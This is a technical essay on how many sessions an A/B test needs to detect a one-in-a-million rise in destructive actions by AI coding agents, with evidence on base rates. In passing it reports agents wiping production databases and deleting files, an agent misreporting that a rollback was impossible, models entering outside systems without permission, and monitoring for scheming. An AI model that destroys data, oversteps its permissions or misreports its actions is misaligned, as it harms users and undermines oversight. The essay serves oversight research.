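| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 23 |

If both arms have the same harm rate, the probability that a given harm occurs in the treatment arm equals that arm's share of the sessions. When the new version gets a tenth of the sessions, this probability is 0.1. If two harms occur, the one-sided probability that both are in the treatment arm is 1%, so two harms can be enough to detect an increase.

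With equal arms, a two-sided test at the 5% level cannot reach significance with fewer than six harms in total. In the running example, a million sessions per arm produce an average of three harms across both arms, and the conditional test has a 0.6% chance of detecting the doubling. At 23.5 million sessions per arm, the number the formula gives for 80% power, the chance is about 77%. Reaching 80% takes about 25 million. Power is lower than the formula predicts because harms come in whole numbers, so the test's false positive rate cannot be set to exactly 5%. With six harms, for example, the highest available rate that does not exceed 5% is 3.1%, and this lower rate reduces power.

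Peña (2012) proves in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* that, for a given rate ratio, power never falls as the total number of harms grows. An analyst with seven harms could always ignore one and run the test for six, so the best test for seven has at least as much power.

But the proof concerns a version of the test that settles borderline splits with a random draw, which few companies would use to decide whether their agent has become more dangerous. Without the random draw, power sometimes falls as the number of harms rises. For example, a two-sided test with six, seven or eight harms can reach significance only if every harm falls in the same arm. If the new version is twice as harmful, each harm has a 2/3 chance of falling in the treatment arm, so the chance that all of them do is 8.8% for six harms and 3.9% for eight.

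Peña uses the theorem to find a sample size that guarantees the target power. The first step is to find a total number of harms at which the test has 89% power. The second is to find enough sessions for an 89% chance of exceeding that total, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.80. For the running example with a two-sided test, this gives about 34 million sessions per arm. This is more than the test needs to reach the target, because tests that fall short of the chosen total often detect the increase anyway. Peña's simulations show power above the target. For an agent, 25 million is the better planning figure.

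### Rival tests and small counts

Przyborowski and Wilenski illustrated their test with a buyer of clover seed. A 100-gram sample taken before shipping contained no seeds of dodder, a weed, and an equal sample taken on arrival contained three. Under the coin-toss argument, the two-sided probability that all three seeds fall in the same sample is 25%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson get 8.8% from the same counts. For two seeds against six, the coin-toss argument gives 28.9%, and Krishnamoorthy and Thomson get 17.5%.

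Their test divides the gap by its estimated standard deviation, as in the sample-size formula. It then pools both samples to estimate a common rate, here 1.5 seeds per sample. Using the Poisson formula, it adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair, assuming both samples have that rate. The sum includes pairs with any total, not only three. With many more possible outcomes, the probabilities come in finer steps, and the test's false-positive rate can get closer to 5%.

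The two methods differ most when harms are few. When the control arm has no harms, Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's two-sided test reaches significance at the 5% level with four harms in the other arm (p = 4.1%), whereas the coin-toss argument gives 12.5%. Both figures are correct, but the coin-toss figure covers only tests that end with exactly four harms. If the versions were equally harmful, one in eight of those tests would split four to none in one direction or the other. Many other tests would end with fewer than four harms and raise no alarm, which keeps the false alarm rate over all tests below 5%.

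A company that runs many tests and wants to limit how often it holds back a harmless new version can reasonably use the rate over all tests. For judging one result of four to none, the 12.5% seems less misleading. In either case, the team should look at the four sessions.

Several simpler tests need only a pocket calculator. The normal approximation compares the gap with its standard deviation. The square-root test compares the square roots of the two counts, and a corrected version, which Gu and colleagues credit to Huffman, first adds 3/8 to each count. The logarithm test compares the logarithms of the counts, replacing a count of zero with 0.5. The likelihood ratio test compares how well one common rate and two separate rates explain the data. The mid-p test is a milder form of the conditional test that counts only half the probability of the observed split.

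With an average of two harms per arm, these tests behave very differently. The last column of the table should be 5% for every test.

| Two-sided 5% test | Harms in treatment that count as an increase if control has none | Real false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, uncorrected | 2 | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 10% |
| Normal approximation | 4 | 4.1% |
| Square root with 3/8 added | 4 | 4.1% |
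| Krishnamoorthy and Thomson | 4 | 4.1% |
| Conditional, mid-p | 5 | 1.7% |
| Conditional | 6 | 0.5% |
| Logarithm | 9 | below 0.1% |

The uncorrected square root is fine for planning a test with dozens of harms, but it is too sensitive to be useful for testing small counts, where it flags an increase at two harms against none. The logarithm test is too conservative and would not flag even eight harms against none.

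The normal approximation does well in this table because the arms are equal. Gu and colleagues also simulated unequal arms. When the control arm was four times the size of the treatment arm and had 16 or fewer expected harms, a one-sided test designed for a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 2.1% or 6.2%, depending on whether the analyst estimated the variance separately for each arm or from the pooled harms. When the control arm was half the size of the treatment arm and had three expected harms, separate estimates gave a rate of 8.9%. These errors matter for tests that start on a small share of traffic, and an exact calculation takes almost no time on a modern computer.

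Most of these differences disappear when the counts are larger. Gu and colleagues reanalyse a study of heart disease in postmenopausal women, which found 30 cases among women who took hormones and 60 in a group of similar size that didn't. Those counts are close to what the agent test would produce. Every method they tried gave a one-sided probability between 0.02% and 0.05%.

The tests also require similar sample sizes. Gu and colleagues calculate that detecting a doubling with 90% power and a one-sided false alarm rate of 5% requires an average of 26 harms in the control arm with the normal approximation, 27 with the conditional test and 25 with a test of Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's type. The formula for the corrected square root gives 29, but this is more than needed, since the simulated power was 94%. In the running example, each of these harms corresponds to a million sessions per arm,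 so the choice of test changes the requirement by a few million sessions per arm at most.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson find differences of similar size in an example about aircraft parts. An airline wants to show that a new component fails half as often as the old one, with 20 planes flying the old part and 10 the new. For 90% power, an approximate formula gives 1,950 flying hours for the old part and 975 for the new. With those hours, the conditional test has an actual power of 88.9%. The conditional test needs 2,026 and 1,013 hours to reach 90%, while their own test needs 1,886 and 943.

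Their test has a much larger advantage when a team wants to show that a rise exceeds a fixed allowance. In one of their cases, the rates are 4 and 1 per unit of observation, and the question is whether the difference is greater than 2. For 80% power, the conditional test needs 91 units in each group, and theirs needs 30. The coin-toss argument works with ratios, and an allowance stated as a difference can't be converted to a single ratio unless the base rate is known. A company that tolerates up to one extra harm per million sessions should therefore avoid the conditional test when checking whether a new version exceeds that limit.

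### Sessions that could not have done harm

Many sessions carry no risk. For example, an agent that only explains code, or has no permission to delete anything, can't wipe a database. Leaving such sessions out raises the rate of harm among the rest, which may seem to make the test more sensitive.

For an ordinary metric, counting only the sessions that the new version can affect reduces the sample needed. Suppose the new version can affect half of all sessions and raises the completion rate in those from 50% to 52%. The rate over all sessions then rises from 50% to 51%, which takes 39,200 sessions per arm to detect. Detecting the rise among affected sessions alone takes about 9,800 of them per arm, which means collecting about 19,600 sessions per arm. The unaffected sessions add noise because half of them succeed and half fail for reasons unrelated to the new version.

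Leaving out sessions that can't do harm doesn't change the test's power, because those sessions always add zero to the count of harms and so add no noise. Suppose a quarter of the sessions in each arm could do harm. Counting only those raises the rates from 1 and 2 per million to 4 and 8 per million, and the formula then gives 5.9 million sessions per arm. But collecting 5.9 million risky sessions still takes 23.5 million sessions per arm, and the two arms have the same 24 and 47 harms as before.

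The team can save storage and computing by discarding some observations without the event. Huang and colleagues tried this with 100,000 observations and 100 events. Keeping all the events and only about 2,000 of the other observations gave 84% power, compared with 85% for the full data. Keeping only 500 of the others reduced power to 77%. Their tests require some observations without the event to estimate how the characteristic is usually distributed. In an A/B test, the random split already sets each arm's share of sessions, so the team can run the conditional test on the harms alone without losing power.

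This equality holds only if the detector labels every session correctly. If it sometimes flags harmless sessions, it adds false harms to both counts, and leaving out the sessions that couldn't have done harm removes some of those false harms.

The team also has to choose sessions by something fixed before the agent started work, such as whether it had permission to delete files. Keeping only the sessions in which the agent deleted something would bring back the problem with counting harm per action. If a new version deleted files in twice as many sessions, with the same risk in each, it would destroy twice as many projects, but the rate per session kept would stay the same.

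## How often agents take destructive actions

Planning a test requires a base rate, but no developer seems to have published one for its customers' agents. The evidence consists of incident reports, a study of public coding logs and a few counts by the companies. These sources differ in their units and definitions of harm, so their figures need some conversion before they can be used to plan a test.

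### Losses without a denominator

The data was recovered in three of the most widely reported losses, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). Replit's agent wiped a database in July 2025 and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's own rollback restored it. PocketOS recovered its data from backups that its hosting company kept separately. In February 2026, an agent working from an outdated record of DataTalks.Club's infrastructure deleted the site's production database and its automatic snapshots. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the confusion to a setup mistake on the owner's new laptop. Amazon's support staff found an internal copy and restored the data a day later.

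SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case from September 2026 in which an agent followed links out of a test folder into live files, deleted them in under two minutes, and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. This account is less certain than the other three, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls it an allegation.

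These cases show that agents sometimes destroy valuable data, but the rate depends on how many sessions the cases came from. Four such losses in 10,000 sessions would make agents unusable for serious work, while four in the 5.2 billion sessions that the running example's product handles in a year would be a rate of less than one in a billion.

Larger collections of incidents also lack denominators. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of sources for *The Agent Incident Registry* and catalogued 487 events from 2022 to September 2026. In 92 of them, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Each event counts once, however many people it hurt. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't supply failure rates because it has no count of deployments. The proportions within the registry also depend on who publishes incidents. Among events in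 which a generative AI system acted, 24% did real harm, but the share is 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer lists 118 failures by coding agents, most of them from six weeks in autumn 2026, and classes 6 as destructive or risky. Dividing these 6 by the 74 session transcripts that the developer analysed for another purpose would give a misleading rate of 8%, because the transcripts begin 16 days after the main list does and cover only one agent product's local sessions.

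Incident reports are more useful for showing what a count might miss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Among cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. That figure probably overstates how often the loss is permanent in general, because people have less reason to write about a file they quickly restored. Users found out only later in 10% of the cases where the time of discovery is known, so a detector that looks only at the session could miss such cases.

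Companies also differ in what they disclose. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by its models. An increase in published incidents may therefore result from more use or more disclosure, as well as from more harm.

### Irreversible actions and destructive actions

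In Anthropic's February 2026 sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude, the company's own model, labeled each call from its context, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The sample covers only Anthropic's models and mixes real work with tests. It can't show whether somebody reviewed an action later, outside the agent.

The 0.8% measures irreversible actions, not destructive ones. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted. A destructive action is unwanted by definition, but it may turn out to be reversible. A count of permanent losses would therefore exclude the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases.

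| | The user wanted it | The user did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | An email to a customer | A deleted version history with no copy |
| Somebody can undo it | An edit to a file with saved versions | A wiped database with a backup elsewhere |

An A/B test for destructive actions should count both cells in the right-hand column, whether or not the loss was permanent. Whether a backup exists depends mostly on the customer and the hosting company, so counting only permanent losses would leave out many cases in which the agent made the same mistake.

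The sample is also too small to measure the harm rate in the running example. At one harm per 40 million actions, 998,481 tool calls would contain 0.025 harms on average, so even a perfect labeller would almost certainly have found none.

### Damage that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rate a test needs, because it counts sessions and grades the damage. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

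GPT-5.4 then graded the damage. Dividing the number of sessions by each count gives the last column:

| Damage | Episodes | Share of episodes | One episode per |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 13 | 0.08% | 1,600 sessions |
| Lost effort or trust only | about 14,590 | 90.50% | 1.4 sessions |
| To the system, easy to reverse | 1,361 | 8.44% | 15 sessions |
| To the system, hard to reverse | 11 | 0.07% | 1,870 sessions |
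| Not visible in the log | about 147 | 0.91% | 140 sessions |

In 76% of the cases where the damage was easily reversed, the agent made an ordinary programming mistake that broke the code it was working on, for example so that it no longer compiled. The other cases include publishing the wrong page on a live site and saving work to the wrong branch of a project.

The 11 cases that were hard to reverse also differ in whether the agent destroyed anything. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. In another, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed existing users' accounts. In a third, an agent published a release without asking but destroyed nothing. A fourth, in which an agent downgraded some software packages, is borderline.

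With 11 cases, the 95% range from chance alone is about 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 3,700 sessions. Labelling errors could matter more. On a random sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's severity grades matched the experts' agreed grades 64% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed on 71%. A sample of 100 would contain 0.07 hard-to-reverse episodes on average, so this check hardly tested that category. If the model wrongly put one episode in a thousand into it, that would produce 16 false cases, more than the 11 it found. Tang and colleagues also ran a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 sessions. Hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes with both models, but that would still be true if the share were more than twenty times as high as 0.07%.

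The study includes only problems that a developer visibly objected to. It misses cases where someone discovers a missing folder a week later or quietly restores it from a backup, which biases the measured rate downward. The choice of projects could bias it in either direction, because the developers had made their logs public, and companies with valuable production databases rarely do that. Agents have also changed since the study period began, and the overall rate of problems per user message fell during it.

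The logs allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's tool calls. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. At that rate, one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,870 sessions is about one per 110,000 calls. If customers' agents behaved like those in the logs, Anthropic's sample would contain about nine such episodes, compared with some 8,000 irreversible actions. Users would then have wanted, or at least accepted, nearly all of the irreversible actions.

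### Counts from the developers

In March 2026, OpenAI published counts from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work) and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of highest-level alerts is 0.3 per million trajectories if there were 10 million trajectories, and 0.06 per million if there were 50 million.

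That limit is lower than the running example's base rate, but it applies only to alerts at the highest level. OpenAI reserves these for severe misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim. An agent that wipes a database through carelessness wouldn't necessarily trigger one. For the same two totals, the rate of moderate alerts is between 20 and 100 per million trajectories. These alerts include tests and many kinds of misbehaviour, so their rate isn't the rate of destructive actions either.

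Newer figures from Anthropic do concern harm of the right severity. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The threshold was actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% met this threshold when users approved actions by hand, and 2.4% did in auto mode, where an automatic check reviews the actions.

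A rate per session also requires the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic did not publish. The 6.3% would mean 63 harms per million sessions if the pipeline flagged one session in 1,000, but only 0.6 per million if it flagged one in 100,000. Not knowing the share for each mode also weakens the comparison between them. If the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, they would have the higher rate of harm per session, even though a smaller percentage of the flagged ones involved harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the comparison would not be an A/B test even with complete figures.

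The importance of the denominator is clearest in Anthropic's September 2026 review of security tests in which its models had entered outside systems without permission. The company found four incidents, made up of seven test runs. Its first search found six of those runs, and a later search covered far more material.

| Transcripts searched | Runs found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from security tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
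| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is nearly 3,000 times the lowest, although the harm is almost the same. Most of the 481 million transcripts had no sign of internet access, so they provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it can reach outside systems. None of the three rates applies to customers, because the models were instructed to carry out attacks in the tests.

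Circumstances matter as much in ordinary coding work. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt ten real incidents and ran two current products, Codex and Claude Code, in each. In nine of them, neither product did any harm in 27 sessions, though the true harm rate in those situations could still be as high as about 11%. In the tenth, placeholder files passed the check that the user relied on, and both products deleted the user's files every time. This contrast suggests that the rate in real use depends heavily on how often customers' systems contain a trap of that kind, so two companies with the same agent could have very different base rates.

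### A range for planning

For planning, it helps to grade destructive actions by what the agent deleted or damaged, regardless of whether anyone later recovers it. The user can repair mild damage within the session. Serious damage destroys work that takes hours or days to rebuild, and catastrophic damage affects a production database or something of similar value. The ranges below are judgements with no stated confidence level.

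| Damage | Plausible base rate per session | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,361 graded episodes |
| Serious | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 graded episodes, only some of them destructive |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million | No direct count |

The mild range starts from Tang and colleagues' rate of 1 in 15. Leaving out broken code lowers that to about 1 in 64, and a team that counts only unwanted deletions would get an even lower rate. For serious damage, all 11 cases give a rate of 1 in 1,870. Counting only the two cases of deleted work and destroyed user accounts gives about 1 in 10,000, but with so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 1 in 85,000 by chance. If some damage was never mentioned in the logs, the true rate could also be above the range.

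The range for catastrophic actions rests on indirect arguments. If none of the 20,574 sessions contained a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is 1 in 6,900. The destroyed user accounts may have been a catastrophe, which would make the estimate about 1 in 20,000. But at that rate, a product with 100 million weekly sessions would destroy 5,000 production systems a week, and very likely more of these losses would have become public. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 a week. For the low end of the range, dividing the registry's 87 harmful failures by 5.2 billion sessions gives 1 in 60 million. Not all of those failures destroyed data, and nobody knows the true number of sessions. However, many losses never reach a registry, so a rate far below 1 in 100 million seems unlikely.

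The running example's rate of 1 in a million fits the catastrophic row but is far too low for destructive actions of all severities combined, since the 11 hard-to-reverse cases alone correspond to more than 500 per million sessions. The true catastrophic rate could be ten times higher than the example's or a hundred times lower, and the required number of sessions would fall or rise in proportion.

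A company can narrow this range with its own logs before it starts a test. If the current version's true rate is 1 per million, 10 million past sessions will contain about ten cases, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. To do this, the company needs a way to detect the cases, and it needs to ask the affected users whether they wanted the deletion.

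## How many sessions a one-in-a-million rise takes, and how long that is

The number of sessions a company needs to detect whether its new version adds one harm per million sessions depends on how often the current version already causes harm. Plausible base rates for serious and catastrophic losses differ by several orders of magnitude, so the company can't plan with a single sample size.

### The same rise at five base rates

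| Current version, harms per million | New version | Rate ratio | Sessions per arm | Extra harms during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 7.9 million | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 23.5 million | 24 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 165 million | 165 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 1.6 billion | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1.001 | 15.7 billion | 15,700 |

All rows assume a two-sided false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%. The last four rows use the formula for two Poisson counts. The first uses the conditional test, which needs at least six harms in the treatment arm to give a significant result when the control arm has none. The treatment arm has an 80% chance of at least six harms when its expected number is 7.9.

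The rise adds the same number of harms in every row, but the counts vary more by chance when the base rate is higher. With 100 million sessions per arm, if the current version does no harm, the gap between the arms averages 100 harms with a standard deviation of 10, which is easy to detect. At a base rate of 10 per million, the arms average 1,000 and 1,100 harms, and the standard deviation of the gap is 46. At 1,000 per million, they average 100,000 and 100,100, with a standard deviation of 447, and the safer version would show more harms in about 41% of tests.

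A test needs about a hundred times as many sessions when the variance is a hundred times larger, because the gap grows in proportion to the number of sessions while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

Miller's sample sizes assume a 10% relative increase, so they shrink as the base rate rises. Here the absolute increase is fixed at one per million, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the base rate as that rate rises.

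A team should therefore count harms of different severity separately. In the public coding logs, the estimated rate of hard-to-reverse cases was more than 500 per million sessions. A new version might wipe one more production database per million sessions. If the team counts wiped databases together with all other hard-to-reverse cases, it needs about 8.4 billion sessions per arm to detect the increase. If it counts them separately and their base rate is 1 per million, it needs 23.5 million per arm.

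The tests in the last two rows may also not be worth running. One extra harm per million sessions hurts the same number of people whatever the base rate. But a product with 100 million weekly sessions and a base rate of 1 in 1,000 already causes 100,000 harms a week, and the new version would add 100. Preventing even 1% of the existing harms would help ten times as many users as catching the rise.

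### From sessions to days

Detecting the rise in the running example, from 1 to 2 per million, takes 47 million sessions across both arms. If a product splits all its traffic evenly between the arms, the length of the test in days is 47 million divided by the product's daily sessions. The test takes about 13 years at 10,000 sessions a day, 47 days at a million, and about half a day at 100 million.

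| Current rate, per million | 10,000 sessions a day | 1 million a day | 100 million a week | 100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 years | 16 days | 1.1 days | 4 hours |
| 1 | 13 years | 47 days | 3.3 days | 11 hours |
| 10 | 90 years | 11 months | 23 days | 3.3 days |
| 100 | 860 years | 8.6 years | 7 months | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 8,600 years | 86 years | 6 years | 10 months |

The third traffic column shows the coding agent from the earlier examples, with 100 million sessions a week. The last column shows seven times as many.

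Few companies would put half their users on an untested version on the first day. If the largest product assigns only 1% of its 100 million daily sessions to each arm, that is a million sessions per arm per day, and the test takes about 24 days.

Zhou and colleagues instead choose the test's length first, count how many users came in a past period of the same length, and work out what share of traffic each arm needs. In their example, a two-week test needs 949 users per arm. If 9,500 users came in the past two weeks, each arm gets 10% of the traffic, but if only 900 came, the team has to plan a longer test and redo the calculation. The product with 100 million weekly sessions would have 200 million in two weeks, so the running example would need about 12% of the traffic in each arm.

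This order suits very large products better, because half a day is too short even if it provides enough sessions. A half-day test runs while one part of the world is at work and another is asleep, and it gives extra weight to heavy users, who are more likely than others to turn up on any given day. A product with 100 million sessions a day would do better to run the test for a full week with 3.4% of its traffic in each arm.

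### How long companies run tests, and on how much traffic

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Tests at these platforms typically last between three days and three months. A social network can learn enough in less than a week, while a travel site has to wait until people book. The paper also cites Gupta and colleagues, who found in 2019 that most tests at 13 organisations ran for two weeks or less.

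At least seven platforms have run longer tests of a single feature, lasting three months or more. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically take four months, and Facebook ran a test of its notifications for more than a year.

Platforms keep tests short partly because many other ideas are waiting to be tested. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year. Waiting longer also seldom changes the decision. In 95% of 200 past tests that Netflix researchers reviewed, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months.

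Tests usually start with a small share of traffic. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) describes a typical test as taking a fixed share of all traffic, such as 1%, and giving half of it to each arm. On a product with 100 million sessions a day, each arm would get 500,000 sessions a day, and the running example would take 47 days.

LinkedIn enlarges a test in steps, which by default put 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of traffic on the new version (Xu, Duan and Huang 2018, *SQR*). At the time, the average test went through four steps of about six days each before a full launch, so it took nearly a month. The early steps limit the damage if something is badly wrong. The 50% step is for measurement, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. Xu and colleagues advise teams to move quickly through the early steps and then stay at 50% for at least a week.

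They also built a program that recommends when to move up. They allowed it up to a 20% chance of recommending a move when the risk is too high, reasoning that LinkedIn can spot bad tests quickly by other means. If the data are still inconclusive by the seventh day, the program assumes there is no effect and recommends the next step. In a replay of 484 past tests, it recommended moving up from the 5% step after a single day in 58% of cases.

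That default is reasonable for clicks and page views, but for a rare harm it amounts to launching without evidence. On the product with 100 million weekly sessions, a day at 5% of traffic gives the new version about 700,000 sessions, in which it would take 1.4 destructive actions on average. Even a week-long test with 1% of traffic in each arm would detect the doubling only 0.6% of the time. On the product with 100 million sessions a day, the same test would detect it 26% of the time.

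The small first step does catch large increases. If the new version took a destructive action in 11 of every million sessions instead of 1, a test with a million sessions per arm would detect the increase 82% of the time.

### How much traffic agent products have

Companies publish user counts for their agents more readily than session counts. OpenAI's Codex grew from 5 million weekly users in June 2026 to 20 million in August. It had fewer than a million in February, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI announced 10 million on 21 July, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*.

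At five sessions per user and week, with all traffic in the test, the time needed has fallen accordingly:

| 2026 | Weekly users | Days for a rise from 1 to 2 per million | Days for a rise from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | under 1 million | over 66 | over 460 |
| Early June | 5 million | 13 | 92 |
| 21 July | 10 million | 7 | 46 |
| August | 20 million | 3 | 23 |

These counts are less reliable than they look. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that OpenAI's July figures combine Codex with ChatGPT Work, an agent for research and office tasks. OpenAI had not said what a person must do to count as active, or within what period. It also reset everyone's usage limits at several milestones and suspended a five-hour cap, so some of the July traffic may have come from people using up a temporary allowance.

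The figure of five sessions a week per user is also an assumption, and it may be too low. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so five sessions would have to average four hours each. If a session lasts one hour, 20 million people with the same habits would start 400 million sessions a week. Anthropic's count of sessions also leaves out use without a person at the keyboard, which it calls a substantial share of activity. Still, 20 million users would each have to start 35 sessions a week to reach 100 million sessions a day, so 100 million is a generous upper limit for an agent product in August 2026.

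This ceiling may soon be exceeded. 鲍 compares the 10 million agent users in July with ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. If all of those ChatGPT users used agents five times a week, there would be about 640 million sessions a day, and the running example would need less than two hours of sessions.

However, new users don't always bring new harms. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Knowledge workers mostly make reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and many of those sessions can't reach a production database. If traffic doubles but the number of dangerous sessions stays the same, it takes just as long to see 70 harms.

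### The argument that an ordinary test cannot do it

These numbers support an argument against relying on A/B tests for rare harm. It has four premises:

1. A test needs several dozen harms to show that a rate has risen from 1 to 2 per million.
2. At that rate, several dozen harms take tens of millions of sessions, which is more than the product has.
3. An ordinary test lasts about two weeks and starts with a small share of the traffic.
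4. The company can't keep the test going until it has enough sessions, because the agent changes, other tests need the traffic, and users remain exposed to the more harmful version.

If all four hold, a rise of one per million will get through an ordinary test unnoticed nearly every time.

The premise that a test needs 70 harms is the most solid, because a team can get by with fewer only by accepting more errors. If it accepts missing the rise half the time, it needs about 11.5 million sessions per arm instead of 23.5 million. Even if the current version never causes the harm, a one-sided conditional test takes 6.7 million sessions per arm. Choosing different error rates may halve the requirement, but it won't reduce it to the hundred thousand or so sessions that a small product has in two weeks.

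To finish within two weeks with all its traffic in the test, a product needs 3.4 million sessions a day, or 4.7 million weekly users at five sessions per user per week. Most companies that build agents have far fewer users. Codex had too few in February 2026 but enough in June. Nearly all products therefore have too little traffic to finish in two weeks, but the few that have enough account for a large part of the exposure.

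Dividing the required number of sessions by today's traffic also overstates the wait for a growing product. Huxiu cites an estimate by the data tracker TickerTrends that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. A product that started with 10,000 sessions a day and kept growing at that rate would collect 47 million sessions in about 17 months, rather than the 13 years it would take at constant traffic. Few products grow that fast for that long, as daily traffic would by then be about 33 times its original level.

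Running A/B tests for two weeks is a habit, and the reasons for it apply poorly to rare harm. The Netflix comparison concerns metrics that two weeks of data can already measure. A test that has recorded one destructive action in one arm and none in the other has too little data to give even a preliminary answer.

Another reason for stopping early is that the same people keep coming back. Li and Yu examined 500 tests at YouTube and found that each additional day narrows the range of uncertainty by less than a day with new users would. If a test runs for T days, the width of its confidence interval, relative to the width after one day, is roughly

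√(1/T + ρ × (T − 1)/T)

where ρ is the correlation between one user's results on different days. When ρ is zero, each day is as good as a new sample. For the number of daily users, 14 days narrowed the interval by only 24%, because somebody who watches YouTube every day one week will probably do so the next week too. For app crashes, they narrowed it by 58%, compared with 73% for new users every day. By this formula, ρ is about 0.11 for crashes, and two weeks of crash data are worth less than six days of data from new users.

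For a harm that occurs in one in a million sessions, ρ should be much closer to zero, because hardly any user experiences the harm twice. A second month of testing would then add nearly as much information as the first, unless the harm keeps happening to the same few users. Extending a test therefore helps more for rare harms than for most metrics. The running example needs 4.7 million weekly users in a two-week test, but only 730,000 in a three-month test.

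Several obstacles may keep a company from running the test for three months, and some are more serious than others.

Changes to the agent are the most serious. After OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, traffic in the first 48 hours was about twice the previous peak. 董 reports that by 12 July the company had rolled back an experimental setting for how hard the model reasons, and had cut the amount of text Codex can take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems. A 47-day test that began on release day would have had both changes in its first week.

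A change that reaches both arms leaves the comparison valid, because the arms still differ only in what the team is testing, although the result now describes a mix of conditions. Revising only the new version is worse, because the earlier sessions then belong to an agent that the company no longer plans to launch. Combining them with the later sessions assumes that the revision had no effect on harm. Sigerson and colleagues list repeated revision among the open problems of long tests, because the result reflects a sequence of versions and nobody knows how to isolate the effect of the last one.

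A long test is also more likely to run into unusual events. Liu and Chamberlain (2018), in *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies*, describe a test at the fashion retailer ASOS in which emails with a discount code seemed to have lost most of their effect. The test had included the Black Friday sales, when 20 times as many emailed customers used the sale discounts as used the code. For an agent, a similar disturbance might be a promotion that brings in many beginners for a week. That would change the base rate of harm in both arms, but it would hardly invalidate the comparison, and a team may even want to know how the new version behaves with beginners.

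Companies can often run many tests without dividing their traffic among them, because one user can take part in many tests at once. Liu and Chamberlain note that Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn each report running hundreds or thousands of tests on any given day. At LinkedIn, most tests assign users independently of one another, so each test can use all the traffic. The same session can be used to test a new menu and a new model, but not two candidate models, since only one model can handle a given session. If a company with 100 million weekly sessions compares four candidate models with the current version at the same time, each of the five arms gets 20 million sessions a week, and the running example takes 8 days instead of 3.3.

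The last obstacle is that the test exposes users to the worse version. The number of extra harms depends on how many sessions that version handles. In the running example, a test with 80% power would cause about 24 extra harms in the treatment arm, whether it takes three days or three months. Launching the new version to everybody without a test would cause 100 extra harms a week on the product with 100 million weekly sessions. Concern for users is therefore a reason to run the test when the base rate is low, but a reason against it at a base rate of 100 per million, because the test would cause about 1,600 extra harms before it could be expected to detect the increase.

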